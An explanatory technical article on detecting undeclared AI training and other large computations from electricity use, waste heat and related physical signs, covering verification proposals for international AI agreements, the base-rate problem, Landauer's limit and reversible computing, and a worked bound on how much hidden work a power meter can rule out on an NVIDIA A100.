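# Detecting large hidden computations from energy use, waste heat and other physical signs

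## Hidden computation and the problem of finding it

Hidden computation is computing that its operator has not declared. It may run at a secret site or in a known data centre alongside declared work. Computers turn nearly all the electricity they draw into heat, so a large computation leaves physical traces, such as current in a cable, warm air above a roof, fans and cooling towers beside a building, and faint radio and acoustic noise near the machines. Researchers in computer security, energy engineering and arms control study how much an outsider can learn from these traces and how far an operator can suppress them.

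The verifier is the outside party that tries to establish what ran without having to trust the operator. Declared work is the computing the operator says is running.

### Where, how much and what kind

People who ask whether computation can stay hidden often conflate three questions: where an unknown computing site is, how much computation ran at a known site, and what kind of computation it was. The computation might be training, which adjusts an AI model's parameters; inference, which uses the finished model to produce answers; or something else, such as a weather simulation.

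Evidence that settles one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. An aerial photograph may establish where a data centre is, but the chillers it shows look much the same whatever the servers are doing. A meter on the power feed helps a verifier estimate the amount of work, but only at a site where someone is allowed to install one. To learn the kind of work, a verifier needs finer detail, such as how power use changes from second to second. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the US research institute RAND, call the step from locating a data centre to determining how it is used a "large leap".

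They also divide the verifier's job into checking that declared work is what the operator claims, that known data centres do nothing else on a large scale, and that no hidden data centres or scattered collections of chips exist. An operator who wants to cheat needs only one gap, so the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance at the weakest of these checks. Perfect meters in every declared building, for example, would not help find an undeclared one.

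### Who is asking

Most people now asking how to find hidden computation are designing international agreements to limit AI training. They fear that a sufficiently capable AI system could do catastrophic harm, and they doubt that any country will hold back unless it can check that its rivals do too. Training a capable model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, so they usually propose a limit on the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 briefly required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*).

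A much stricter draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California group that wants to halt progress towards superhuman AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any cluster of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a monitored facility. The H100 is an AI chip that NVIDIA introduced in 2022, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. To find existing chips, the coalition would combine supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, intelligence work, whistleblowers, surprise inspections and monitoring of power consumption.

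Such plans often include physical detection. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and found satellite surveillance in six and power monitoring in five. But Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips from the factory onwards to searching for secret data centres. They argue that few companies can make the chips, and that operators can now spread one training run over many sites, none of which need be conspicuous. Baker and colleagues add that counting chips is less intrusive than monitoring electricity, because electricity has countless innocent uses and AI chips have few. Chip records are incomplete, however. Koopmanschap and Barten infer from public estimates that hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips have no known owner, and a verifier would still have to find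 those chips by looking for the buildings that house them.

Governments have begun to discuss the underlying risk but have not settled how to check whether promises are kept. Concern about catastrophe put AI at the top of the agenda for the 2026 meeting of Presidents Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The two leaders agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how that would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

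### Why the verifier wants sensors outside the machine

Modern chips have counters that record their activity, memory traffic and clock speed, and software can read these to learn what a computer did. But Kimpson and colleagues point out that the operator controls the chips that produce the readings. Making the readings trustworthy against a determined cheat would require tamper-resistant circuits and certified monitoring firmware that do not yet exist. Cryptographic proofs that a training run happened as described also need the operator's cooperation.

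A verifier can avoid that dependence with a sensor outside the chips, such as a meter on the power feed or an antenna, microphone or thermal camera beside the rack. The sensor's readings reach the verifier without passing through the operator's hardware or software, and the verifier could add it to an existing data centre and guard it physically. Baker and colleagues count such sensors as one of six largely independent ways to verify an agreement, along with security features in the chips, taps on the network, whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. They say the sensor approach has unsolved technical problems, and they rank satellite images lower still, as a supplement.

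An accurate reading can still be ambiguous. The operator cannot forge a trusted power meter's output but does control nearly everything that determines it, including the fans, the clock speeds, the number formats and how many machines sit idle. The verifier may therefore get a correct measurement of a process that the operator has disguised as something else.

### From the grid to the chip, and out as heat

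Electricity reaches a data centre from the grid, from on-site generators, or from both. A large data centre typically receives it at about 13,800 volts. *EasyRider* (2026), an engineering paper on power swings in AI training, describes how it gets from there to the processors. An on-site substation first lowers the voltage. The power then passes through uninterruptible power supplies (UPS), which are battery-backed units that bridge an outage, and through distribution units that divide it among the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. Power supplies in the racks and regulators on the circuit boards lower the voltage to the 0.8–1.2 volts that a processor needs.

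Some electricity is lost at each stage on its way to the chips. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the losses at 2–3% in distribution, 2–4% in the uninterruptible power supply, 4–6% in the rack supplies and 8–12% in the regulators next to the chips. Together, these losses mean that 77–85% of the electricity reaches the chips, and the rest becomes heat inside the building.

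Almost all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, because the chip does no mechanical work and stores no lasting energy. The European company Qarnot Computing installs computers in residential buildings as electric radiators, and *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026) puts the efficiency of this arrangement at nearly 100%.

In a modern AI data centre, heat from the chips first enters a liquid that flows through metal plates mounted on them. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by the AI research group Epoch AI, explains that this coolant passes its heat to water, which carries it out of the server rooms. The operator can then use a water-cooled chiller, which works like a refrigerator and pumps the heat into another loop of water that runs to a cooling tower and partly evaporates, or an air-cooled chiller, which blows outside air over its coils and evaporates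 no water. The chiller's compressor and the tower's fans typically run on large induction motors connected directly to the grid, according to *EMT Modeling and Coordinated Mode-Transition Ride-Through Control of Modern Data Centers* (2026), so the cooling plant is a visible part of the site's electrical load.

Some sites can do without chillers. Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026), in *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, simulated liquid-cooled data centres in 57 cities across 19 climate zones. If the racks can accept water at 33 °C, cooling towers alone are enough for at least 99.5% of the year in every zone. With dry coolers, which are radiators with fans, the racks may have to accept water as warm as 49 °C. Dropping the chiller saves electricity but doesn't reduce the servers' heat, which must still reach the outside air through sizeable equipment. Towers also need water,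 which Zhang and colleagues estimate at 0.38 to 2.63 litres per kilowatt-hour of computing, or 38 to 263 cubic metres an hour for 100 megawatts of computers.

### How to state the size of a site

Power figures for data centres are easy to misread because they refer to different points along this path. Epoch AI defines IT power as the power available to servers, network equipment and storage, excluding cooling and other overhead. Facility power includes that overhead and is typically 20–50% higher. Engineers express the relation as power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the facility's energy use divided by that of its IT equipment over the same period.

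PUE varies a good deal. The Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) reports an average of 1.52 across the sites it surveyed, and 1.36 when large sites are given more weight. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the best current liquid-cooled designs could reach 1.07 or 1.08. This spread makes it hard for a verifier to work out how much power the computers use from a facility's total. If the verifier knows only from the utility's records that a facility draws 100 megawatts, the computers could be using 66 megawatts, at a PUE of 1.52, or 93, at 1.08. The 27-megawatt difference would run a sizeable AI data centre.

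Chips use only part of the IT power. In Epoch AI's estimate for a site with recent NVIDIA hardware, the other server parts multiply the chips' draw by 1.53, network switches and similar equipment multiply it by another 1.14, and the building by 1.4, for a combined factor of 2.44. The AI chips therefore account for about 41% of facility power at full load. Sites seldom run at full load, and Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60–80% of capacity.

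Because chips differ, computing capacity is commonly measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one NVIDIA H100. Scher and colleagues define this as 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, while Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses the H100's speed on 8-bit numbers, which is twice as high. Both definitions count an H100 as one, but a chip that handles 8-bit numbers no faster than 16-bit ones counts for half as much under Epoch AI's definition as under Scher and colleagues'.

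An H100 and its share of the server draw roughly one kilowatt, and the figures for real sites are similar. Colossus 2 in Memphis has 946 megawatts of IT power for 1.112 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's estimates, or 0.85 kilowatts each. Amazon's site at New Carlisle in Indiana, which uses different chips, has 1.27 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Ten thousand H100-equivalents therefore need about 10 megawatts of IT power, or perhaps 12 to 15 megawatts measured at the facility's meter.

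### Two ways to be wrong

Any test for hidden computation misses some real cases and flags some innocent ones. Its detection rate is the share of real cases it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of innocent cases it flags. A test can have excellent rates and still be close to useless for searching a country, because innocent cases so outnumber real ones that most flags are false alarms. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem.

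Suppose a country has a million buildings that could house a forbidden computing site, and ten of them do. A verifier applies a test with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden sites | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Innocent buildings | about 10,000 | about 989,990 | 999,990 |

The test finds nine of the ten sites but also raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one in a thousand flagged buildings has a hidden site. In general, if *p* is the share of buildings with a hidden site, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of flagged buildings that have a hidden site is *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). For even odds that an alarm is real, the false-alarm rate in this example would have to fall from 1% to about 0.0009%, or nine in every million buildings without a hidden site.

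A second test helps if its mistakes are unrelated to the first test's. With the same error rates, it would cut the 10,000 false alarms to about 100 and keep eight of the ten sites, leaving a list short enough for inspectors to visit. But tests with unrelated mistakes are hard to find. A cold-storage warehouse, for example, draws heavy power and has chillers on its roof, so it would set off both a power test and an image test for the same innocent reason. Small facilities are even harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that they look more like ordinary buildings, and that there are more ordinary buildings of that size to confuse them with.

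False alarms are easier to manage at declared sites. If a verifier tests 500 listed data centres once, a 1% false-alarm rate produces about five false alarms, which staff can investigate. But repeating the test every day would produce about 1,800 a year.

### From energy to heat to evidence

A large computation uses a lot of energy, which leaves as heat, and an outsider can detect that heat or at least see the equipment that removes it. How strong this case for physical detection is depends first on what counts as large.

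An H100 that performs 989 trillion operations a second on one kilowatt uses about one picojoule, a trillionth of a joule, per operation. At that rate, the thresholds in the proposals can be converted directly into power.

| Training run | Energy at 1 picojoule per operation | Average power over 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 2.8 megawatt-hours | 1.2 kilowatts |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 280 megawatt-hours | 116 kilowatts |
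| 10²⁶ FLOP | 28 gigawatt-hours | 11.6 megawatts |

These figures assume that the chips run at their full rated speed. Real training runs are slower, and at half speed the energy would be close to double. Cooling adds to the total. A run at the old American reporting threshold needs about as much power as a small industrial site for more than three months. A run at the limit that Scher and colleagues propose needs about as much as a single dense rack of AI servers, or a hundred American homes. An operator willing to wait two years could reach that limit with sixteen H100s running at full speed and drawing about 16 kilowatts.

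Chip designers also keep lowering the energy per operation. The physical minimum, set by the Landauer limit on the heat from erasing a bit, is far below what any chip now on sale uses. If chips became ten times as efficient, the run of 10²⁴ operations would need about 12 kilowatts for its hundred days.

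## Why computing produces heat, and how little it could produce

The picojoule that an H100 spends on each operation reflects how engineers build chips today. Whether there is a minimum that no design could get below is an older question, which *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, 2025) traces to lectures John von Neumann gave in 1948. Such a minimum would matter to a verifier because no operator could engineer it away.

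### The cost of erasing a bit

In *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961), Rolf Landauer of IBM linked the minimum heat from computing to steps he called logically irreversible, meaning that their output does not determine their inputs. Resetting a bit to 1 is logically irreversible because the bit could have been 0 or 1 before. An AND gate is too, because it outputs 0 for three of its four possible pairs of inputs.

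Suppose a memory cell consists of a particle that sits in one of two identical wells, the left for 0 and the right for 1. The cell's entropy is *S* = *k* ln *W*, where *W* is the number of microscopic arrangements open to it and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. A cell that may equally well hold 0 or 1 has twice as many arrangements open to it as a cell that certainly holds 1. A reset therefore halves *W* and lowers the cell's entropy by *k* ln 2. Total entropy cannot fall, according to the second law of thermodynamics, so the surroundings must gain at least *k* ln 2. Surroundings at temperature *T* gain entropy *Q*/*T* when they absorb heat *Q*, which gives

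*Q* ≥ *kT* ln 2.

At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this Landauer limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit. It is proportional to temperature, so a colder computer has a lower minimum. An AND gate with random inputs loses 1.19 bits, so its minimum is 1.19 times that for erasing one bit.

Landauer pointed out that one can push the particle over the barrier and recover the energy as it rolls down the other side only if one knows which well it starts in. A computer applies the same force whatever the data, and without friction no single force can bring the particle to rest in the same place from both starting positions. If a force could do this, the same motion run backwards would lead from one starting point to two different ends, which the laws of mechanics forbid.

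In *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (2011), Charles Bennett states the principle more generally. Whenever a computer merges two logical states into one, entropy must rise by a corresponding amount in the parts of the machine that carry no information, or in its environment. Rejoining two branches of a program counts as a merger, even if no instruction explicitly erases anything. Bennett adds that the entropy usually leaves as heat, but a machine could in principle disorder its surroundings in some other way.

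### Tests on single particles

The principle went untested for about fifty years because the heat from one bit is too small to measure directly. Physicists first had to learn to calculate it from a particle's path through a known field of force.

A French and German team reported the first test of the Landauer limit in 2012, and *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes the method in detail. The team held a silica bead, two micrometres across, in water with a laser that switched rapidly between two points. This created two wells, which represented the two values of a bit. To erase the bit, they dimmed the laser to lower the barrier between the wells, moved the water to drag the bead to one side, and turned the laser up again. In slow cycles, the average heat levelled off at the Landauer limit. But the bead ended in the intended well at most about 95%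 of the time, and the minimum heat is lower when erasure sometimes fails. A 5% failure rate reduces it from 0.69 *kT* to 0.49 *kT*.

Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, achieved complete erasure. They tracked a fluorescent particle with a camera and adjusted the voltages around it every hundredth of a second, so that it moved as if it were in a double well with a high barrier. Extrapolated to infinitely slow cycles, the work was 0.71 ± 0.03 *kT*, compared with a predicted 0.69 *kT*. In a control, they lowered and raised the barrier without tilting the wells, so that the particle could end up on either side and the cycle erased nothing. This took only 0.05 ± 0.03 *kT*, which is strong evidence that the work in the erasure cycle comes from merging two states and not from handling the particle.

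Faster erasure takes more energy. The excess over the limit is inversely proportional to the duration of the erasure, and by Jun and colleagues' fit, a 15-second cycle still takes about 2.1 *kT*, three times the limit. These figures cover only the work done on the particle, not the energy used by the camera, the laser and the computer that ran the experiment.

*Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath* (Dago and Bellon, 2026) reports erasing a bit with, on average, only 78% of the energy set by the Landauer limit. The bit was a tiny vibrating beam, and a feedback circuit drew energy out of the beam by delaying the switch between wells. The circuit has to store a record of which well the beam last occupied, and the 78% excludes the energy needed to clear that record, so Dago and Bellon do not conclude that Landauer's principle is false.

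### Objections to the principle

Some philosophers of physics still dispute Landauer's principle. John Earman and John Norton argued in the 1990s that it either follows from the second law, and so adds nothing to physics, or lacks independent support. Bennett grants much of this and defends the principle mainly as a way to explain which steps of a computation must produce heat. The dispute hardly matters for a verifier, because a consequence of the second law limits an operator just as strictly as a separate law would.

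Another of Norton's objections would raise the minimum. Norton (2026), in *Too Good to Be True*, argues that the usual analyses neglect thermal fluctuations, the random jostling that can push a molecular-scale process back to where it started. To make completion *R* times as likely as reversal, the process has to create entropy of at least *k* ln *R*. Myrvold and Norton (2023), in *On Norton’s “…Shook…” and Myrvold’s “Shakin’…”*, calculate that odds of 20 to 1 require about 3*k* of entropy, which at temperature *T* means 3*kT* of heat, more than four times the Landauer limit. This requirement applies to every step, whether or not it erases anything.

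James Ladyman and colleagues had earlier argued that a machine able to erase information with less heat than the limit would make it possible to violate the second law of thermodynamics. Norton challenged the consistency of their proof in 2011, and Ladyman and Robertson defended the proof in *Landauer Defended* (2013). Norton also objected that the proof relied on reversible processes that fluctuations rule out. In a separate 2014 reply, Ladyman and Robertson argued that Norton had not established this, but acknowledged a concern about assuming that molecular-scale processes can run with negligible dissipation. Wayne Myrvold's *Shakin' All Over* (2020) derives Landauer's principle from statistical mechanics without assuming that reversible processes exist. Myrvold also argues that slow enough changes can bring the average dissipation as close to zero as one likes, even if individual runs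 vary widely.

Myrvold and Norton agree in their joint note that their results are compatible, because Myrvold counts the entropy produced in the memory and the heat bath around it, while Norton also includes the machinery that drives the change. An operator has to power that machinery too, so Norton's accounting is closer to what a meter would record.

Norton also objects that the principle rests on confusing uncertainty about a stored bit with physical randomness. A computation's inputs determine its bits, so by the usual entropy formula, clearing a largely predictable bit should release less than *k* ln 2 of entropy. But every proposed procedure at some point lets the memory move randomly between both states, which releases *k* ln 2 regardless of the data. Bennett describes the same extra entropy as waste, produced when a device that could have merged two states receives only one. So despite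 their disagreement, *kT* ln 2 of heat per erased bit is a reasonable lower bound for an ordinary computer.

### Why present chips dissipate far more

A picojoule is about 350 million times the Landauer limit. Part of the gap exists because one arithmetic operation erases many bits. A circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers has very roughly a thousand logic gates. If each gate erases about one bit, a chip that uses a picojoule per multiplication uses about 350,000 times the limit for each bit erased.

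Most of what remains comes from the way chips represent bits. A gate typically signals a 1 by charging a wire and the transistors connected to it, and signals a 0 by draining that charge to ground. Draining the charge turns the stored energy, ½*CV*², into heat, where *C* is the capacitance and *V* is the voltage. For a capacitance of one femtofarad (10⁻¹⁵ farads) at 0.8 volts, that is 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules, or about 110,000 times the Landauer limit. Chips also use energy to move data to and from memory and to distribute clock signals, and they lose some to current that leaks through transistors that are nominally off.

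Lower voltages save energy, but they make circuits slower and leave less margin for noise and manufacturing defects. Landauer argued in 1961 that dissipation "has a real function and is not just an unnecessary nuisance". A gate receives slightly imperfect signals and has to produce a clean 0 or 1, and dissipation removes the imperfections that would otherwise build up from one gate to the next.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues blame much of the inefficiency on volatile memory, which needs power to retain its contents. *Learning optimal erasure of a Static Random Access Memory* (2024) cites measurements on real memory cells in which the heat rose in proportion to the duration of the operation. In the particle experiments, by contrast, slower erasure produced less heat. Leakage could explain the difference, because a cell that leaks current for as long as it has power produces more heat the longer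 the operation takes.

### A large training run at the limit

A run of 10²⁶ operations, the old American reporting threshold, takes about 28 gigawatt-hours on present chips but would take about 80 kilowatt-hours at the Landauer limit, assuming a thousand erasures per operation.

Norton's objection gives a higher figure. To expect about one reversal in the run's 10²⁹ steps, an operator would need odds of about 10²⁹ to 1 that each step completes. Each step would then dissipate 67 *kT*.

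| | Energy per operation (joules) | Energy for the run (joules) | Average power over 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present chip, 1 picojoule | 10⁻¹² | 10¹⁴ | 11.6 megawatts |
| Norton's cost, 1,000 steps per operation | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2.8 × 10¹⁰ | 3.2 kilowatts |
| Landauer limit, 1,000 erasures per operation | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 2.9 × 10⁸ | 33 watts |

The assumption of a thousand erasures is rough, but assuming ten thousand would raise the last figure only to 330 watts. For comparison, a laptop can draw 33 watts and an electric oven about three kilowatts. An ordinary computer must therefore give off some heat, but the physical minimum need not be large enough for anyone outside the building to notice. Where physical detection works, it works because the chips people can buy give off far more heat than that minimum.

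### Computing without erasing

Even the 33-watt minimum applies only to computers that erase information. Reversible computing aims to avoid this limit by using steps whose inputs can always be worked out from their outputs. One building block is the Toffoli gate, which passes two bits through unchanged and flips a third if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it becomes the AND of the other two. Passing all three bits through the gate again restores their original values.

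Landauer had considered a similar three-bit device in 1961 but doubted that a useful computer could work this way, because each step would leave behind extra bits that the machine would eventually have to erase. Bennett's *Logical Reversibility of Computation* (1973) showed how to clear these bits without erasing them. Because they record the history of the computation, the machine can copy its answer into blank memory and then run backwards, which returns every intermediate bit to its initial value and leaves only the input and the answer. By 1991, in *Information is Physical*, Landauer accepted that there is no minimum amount of energy that a computer must dissipate per step.

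Bennett's method takes about twice as many steps and, in its simplest form, needs enough memory to hold the whole history. Storing one bit for each operation in a run of 10²⁶ operations would take more storage than exists in the world. A practical machine would have to clear its history by running backwards after short stretches, and researchers have studied how to use less memory by taking more time.

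It is harder to avoid dissipation without giving up speed. Edward Fredkin and Toffoli imagined a computer made of colliding billiard balls that would run at constant speed without dissipation, but only if it were completely isolated from heat and noise. Bennett's designs tolerate random thermal motion and use it to move the computation forward, but their dissipation per step falls to zero only as their speed does. Norton denies that such a machine is reversible. He compares its operation to the expansion of a gas into empty space, which creates entropy even though it gives off no heat, and says Bennett should have tracked entropy rather than energy.

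Engineers can apply the same idea to electronic circuits by raising and lowering the voltage gradually and returning the charge to the power supply. A ramp that lasts twenty times the circuit's natural charging time loses only about a tenth as much energy as an abrupt switch. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019), by Michael Frank, a researcher in reversible computing, describes a test in which moving charge slowly through a resistor dissipated much less than *kT* ln 2, provided that the transfer erased no information. But slower circuits leak current for longer during each operation, and an operator would need more of them to finish a run on time. Those extra chips would be easier for a verifier to find through sales records.

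Errors also limit how much heat a machine can avoid producing. To correct an error, the machine has to bring the faulty state and the correct one to the same result, and this merger releases heat as any other does. Bennett described the thermodynamics of error correction as a subject in its infancy.

Working hardware is still rudimentary. In September 2025 the London company Vaire Computing reported that its first test chip, Ice River, had recovered energy in an array of capacitors and in a shift register, a circuit that passes bits along a line. The chip did not demonstrate computation with reversible logic gates. The company plans a processor for AI inference in 2027.

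### How quickly ordinary chips are improving

Conventional chips are becoming more efficient without any of this. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has the computing capacity of 199,000 H100 chips on 237 megawatts of IT power. By the third quarter of 2028, Epoch AI expects it to have the capacity of 904,000 on 395 megawatts, which is 4.5 times the computing capacity for two-thirds more power.

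The estimates assign 79 megawatts to each building, which makes the gain easy to compare between buildings. The figures below for energy per operation assume that the chips run at their full rated speed on 8-bit numbers. Under these assumptions, an H100 uses about half a picojoule per operation.

| Building | In operation | H100-equivalents added | Picojoules per 8-bit operation |
|---|---|---|---|
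| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | 1.0 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | 0.83 |
| 3 | June 2026 | 111,000 | 0.36 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 304,000 | 0.13 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 401,000 | 0.10 |

Energy per operation fell by a factor of 2.8 between the first and third buildings, in a little over two years. The fifth building is projected to use a tenth as much energy per operation as the first, though this depends on assumptions about chips that Google has not yet installed. Even then, each operation would use tens of thousands of times the Landauer minimum for erasing a thousand bits, so the limit will not halt progress soon.

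At 0.10 picojoules per operation, a run of 10²⁶ 8-bit operations would need about 1.2 megawatts for a hundred days. The computers in each of the five buildings would give off about the same heat at full load, but the fifth building could do ten times as much computing as the first. A verifier who knew the heat output but not which chips were inside could misjudge the amount of computation by a factor of ten.

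## How much hidden work an energy reading can rule out

At a declared site, a verifier can at least find out which chips are inside. Kimpson and colleagues studied a case that favours the verifier, who knows the machine's type and has a trustworthy meter on its power supply and a declaration of its work. They calculated how much extra work the operator could do before the energy use exceeded what the declared work might explain. For an NVIDIA A100, the AI chip that preceded the H100, the limit is 1.16 times what the chip could do at full speed in the declared number format.

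### Why one reading fits many amounts of work

Part of a computer's power rises with the rate at which it works, and the rest does not:

*P* = *rF* + *P*₀.

Here *P* is the power in watts, *F* is the number of operations per second, *r* is the energy per operation in joules, and *P*₀ is the overhead, which includes leakage, idle circuits and cooling. A verifier who knew *r* and *P*₀ could calculate *F* from a power reading, but the operator can change both. Suppose the meter reads 300 watts and the overhead is 80 watts. The other 220 watts could power 100 trillion operations per second at 2.2 picojoules each, or 200 trillion at 1.1 picojoules.

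The energy per operation depends on how much charge the chip moves. A chip with a clock speed of *f* cycles per second spends *αCV*²*f* watts on switching, where *C* is the total capacitance of its circuits, *α* is the fraction of that capacitance that switches in a cycle, and *V* is the voltage. If it completes *N* operations per cycle, then *F* = *Nf*, and dividing the switching power by *F* gives

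*r* = *αCV*²/*N*.

The clock speed cancels out, but it still matters indirectly because a faster clock needs a higher voltage. The other quantities depend on the number format, the values of the numbers, and how far the data travel.

A chip's power use depends partly on the values it processes, because circuits use energy when bits change. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reviews the evidence, including an experiment in which an NVIDIA A100 drew 67% more power and ran about 4% slower when multiplying matrices of random values than when multiplying fixed-value matrices of the same size. The original study, *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022), attributes the difference mainly to how much the values change from one row or column to the next. *ZYFA* (2026) reports a similar effect on AMD's MI355X. With the same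 instructions, the chip kept its clock at 2.34 GHz when the values were constant but slowed to 1.91–1.97 GHz when they were random.

Operators can also change the voltage by limiting a chip's power. In *Green500* (2026), a study of a computing cluster's efficiency, lowering the limit from 700 watts per chip to 450 cut the energy used for a standard benchmark by 20% and the speed by 11%.

Two programs can draw the same power while working at different speeds. In *Joule is FLOP*, Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026) compared programs for the same matrix multiplication on NVIDIA's newer B200 chip, which held its power close to a limit of 1,000 watts. Their own program used 5.6% less energy per multiplication than the best standard one, so it ran about 5% faster.

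Someone who knows exactly what ran can predict the energy well. When Liu and colleagues assumed a fixed energy per operation, their predictions were off by 5.9% on average and 25% at worst. When they also accounted for the voltage and for how much data moved along each path in the chip, the errors fell to 0.69% and 2.4%. So most of the ambiguity comes from what the verifier doesn't know about the work, rather than from erratic hardware. But the data-movement counts came from the chip's own counters, which the operator controls. Baker and colleagues expect that a verifier with only energy readings might get no more than a "menu of options", with one number of operations if the chip was training a model and another if it was running one.

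Recording the power second by second does not narrow the estimate if *r* and *P*₀ can vary freely, because only the total energy limits the total work. Real chips cannot change their power arbitrarily, so a detailed trace might help a little. Such a trace is more useful for identifying the kind of work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) compares a chip's current with earlier recordings of the work its operator declared.

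### Deriving the bound

The bound, β, is the most hidden work that the energy reading cannot rule out, expressed as a fraction of the work the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format. Both energy and time limit the hidden work.

Suppose that over a period *T* the machine performs *D* declared operations at *r* joules each and *X* hidden operations at *c* joules each, and that the overhead uses *E*₀. The meter then records

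*E* = *rD* + *cX* + *E*₀.

The verifier knows *D* and takes it for granted that the declared work really ran. About the rest, the verifier knows only that *r* lies between a low value *r*₁ and a high value *r*₂, and that the overhead power lies in a range of width Δ*P*₀. An honest operator might have the highest cost and the highest overhead, so the verifier has to accept any reading up to that level. An operator whose declared work costs only *r*₁, and whose overhead is at its lowest, could spend the difference on hidden work:

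*X* ≤ [(*r*₂ − *r*₁)*D* + Δ*P*₀*T*] / *c*.

Let *M* be the machine's top speed in the declared format, so that its capacity over the period is *MT*, and let *h* = *D*/(*MT*) be the share of that capacity the operator declares. Dividing by *MT* gives the energy cap:

*X*/(*MT*) ≤ *sh* + *b*, where *s* = (*r*₂ − *r*₁)/*c* and *b* = Δ*P*₀/(*cM*).

This cap rises with *h* because more declared work can hide more undeclared work. The slope *s* is the uncertainty in the energy used by a declared operation, divided by the energy used by a hidden one. The constant *b* is the amount of hidden work that could go undetected because the overhead is uncertain, even on a machine the operator says is idle.

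The limit from time falls as *h* rises. The declared work takes up at least *hT* of the period, which leaves at most (1 − *h*)*T*. If the hidden work uses a number format that the chip processes γ times as fast as the declared one, the capacity cap is

*X*/(*MT*) ≤ (1 − *h*)γ.

For any given *h*, β is the smaller of the two caps. The operator chooses *h*, so the verifier has to plan for the worst case, which is where the rising line meets the falling one. Setting *sh* + *b* equal to (1 − *h*)γ gives

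*h*∗ = (γ − *b*)/(*s* + γ) and β∗ = γ(*s* + *b*)/(*s* + γ),

provided that *b* is less than γ.

### The numbers for an A100

Kimpson and colleagues measured *r* by running matrix multiplications of a fixed size, which contain a known number of operations, and dividing the energy used by that number. They tried 60 combinations of number format, values and data location. The results ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules per operation, a 25-fold difference. Changing only the number format changed the energy by a factor of 13.5, compared with 1.88 for the values and 1.04 for the data location. Location would probably matter more in work that fetches more data for each operation. The researchers assume that the verifier can check the declared number format, which removes the largest source of uncertainty. For 16-bit floating-point numbers, the range is 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation.

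The chip's idle power ranged from 62.9 watts when cold to 96.2 watts just after heavy work. Allowing for a 5% error in the readings widens this 33.3-watt range to 41.2 watts.

They measured *c* by running the same declared work in a series of ten-second windows and adding different amounts of extra work. Each extra operation on 8-bit integers used 0.53 picojoules, and the calculation uses the lower confidence limit, 0.51. An extra operation uses less energy than the average operation because the chip is already using energy for leakage and other overhead.

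| Quantity | Value for an A100 |
|---|---|
| *r*₁ and *r*₂, lowest and highest energy per declared operation | 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules |
| *c*, lowest energy per hidden operation | 0.51 picojoules |
| Δ*P*₀, range of the overhead | 41.2 watts |
| *M*, top speed with 16-bit numbers | 312 trillion operations per second |
| γ, speed with 8-bit integers relative to 16-bit numbers | 2 |

The slope is *s* = (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51 ≈ 2.14. Performing 312 trillion operations a second at 0.51 picojoules each takes 159 watts, so *b* = 41.2/159 ≈ 0.26. The worst case is then

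*h*∗ = (2 − 0.26)/(2.14 + 2) ≈ 0.42 and β∗ = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26)/(2.14 + 2) ≈ 1.16.

The bound can exceed one because it is measured relative to the chip's capacity for 16-bit work, and the chip does 8-bit integer work twice as fast. If the declared work takes 42% of the time, the chip could use the remaining 58% to do 8-bit work equal to 1.16 times that capacity. The operator would declare 131 trillion operations a second, and the verifier could not rule out another 362 trillion.

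If the hidden work also has to use 16-bit numbers, γ falls to 1 and *c* rises to 0.76 picojoules, which lowers β∗ to 0.66. Kimpson and colleagues consider this figure more realistic for secretly training a leading model, because 8-bit integers are poorly suited to training. The argument is weaker for newer chips, which can also process 8-bit floating-point numbers. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model largely in that format.

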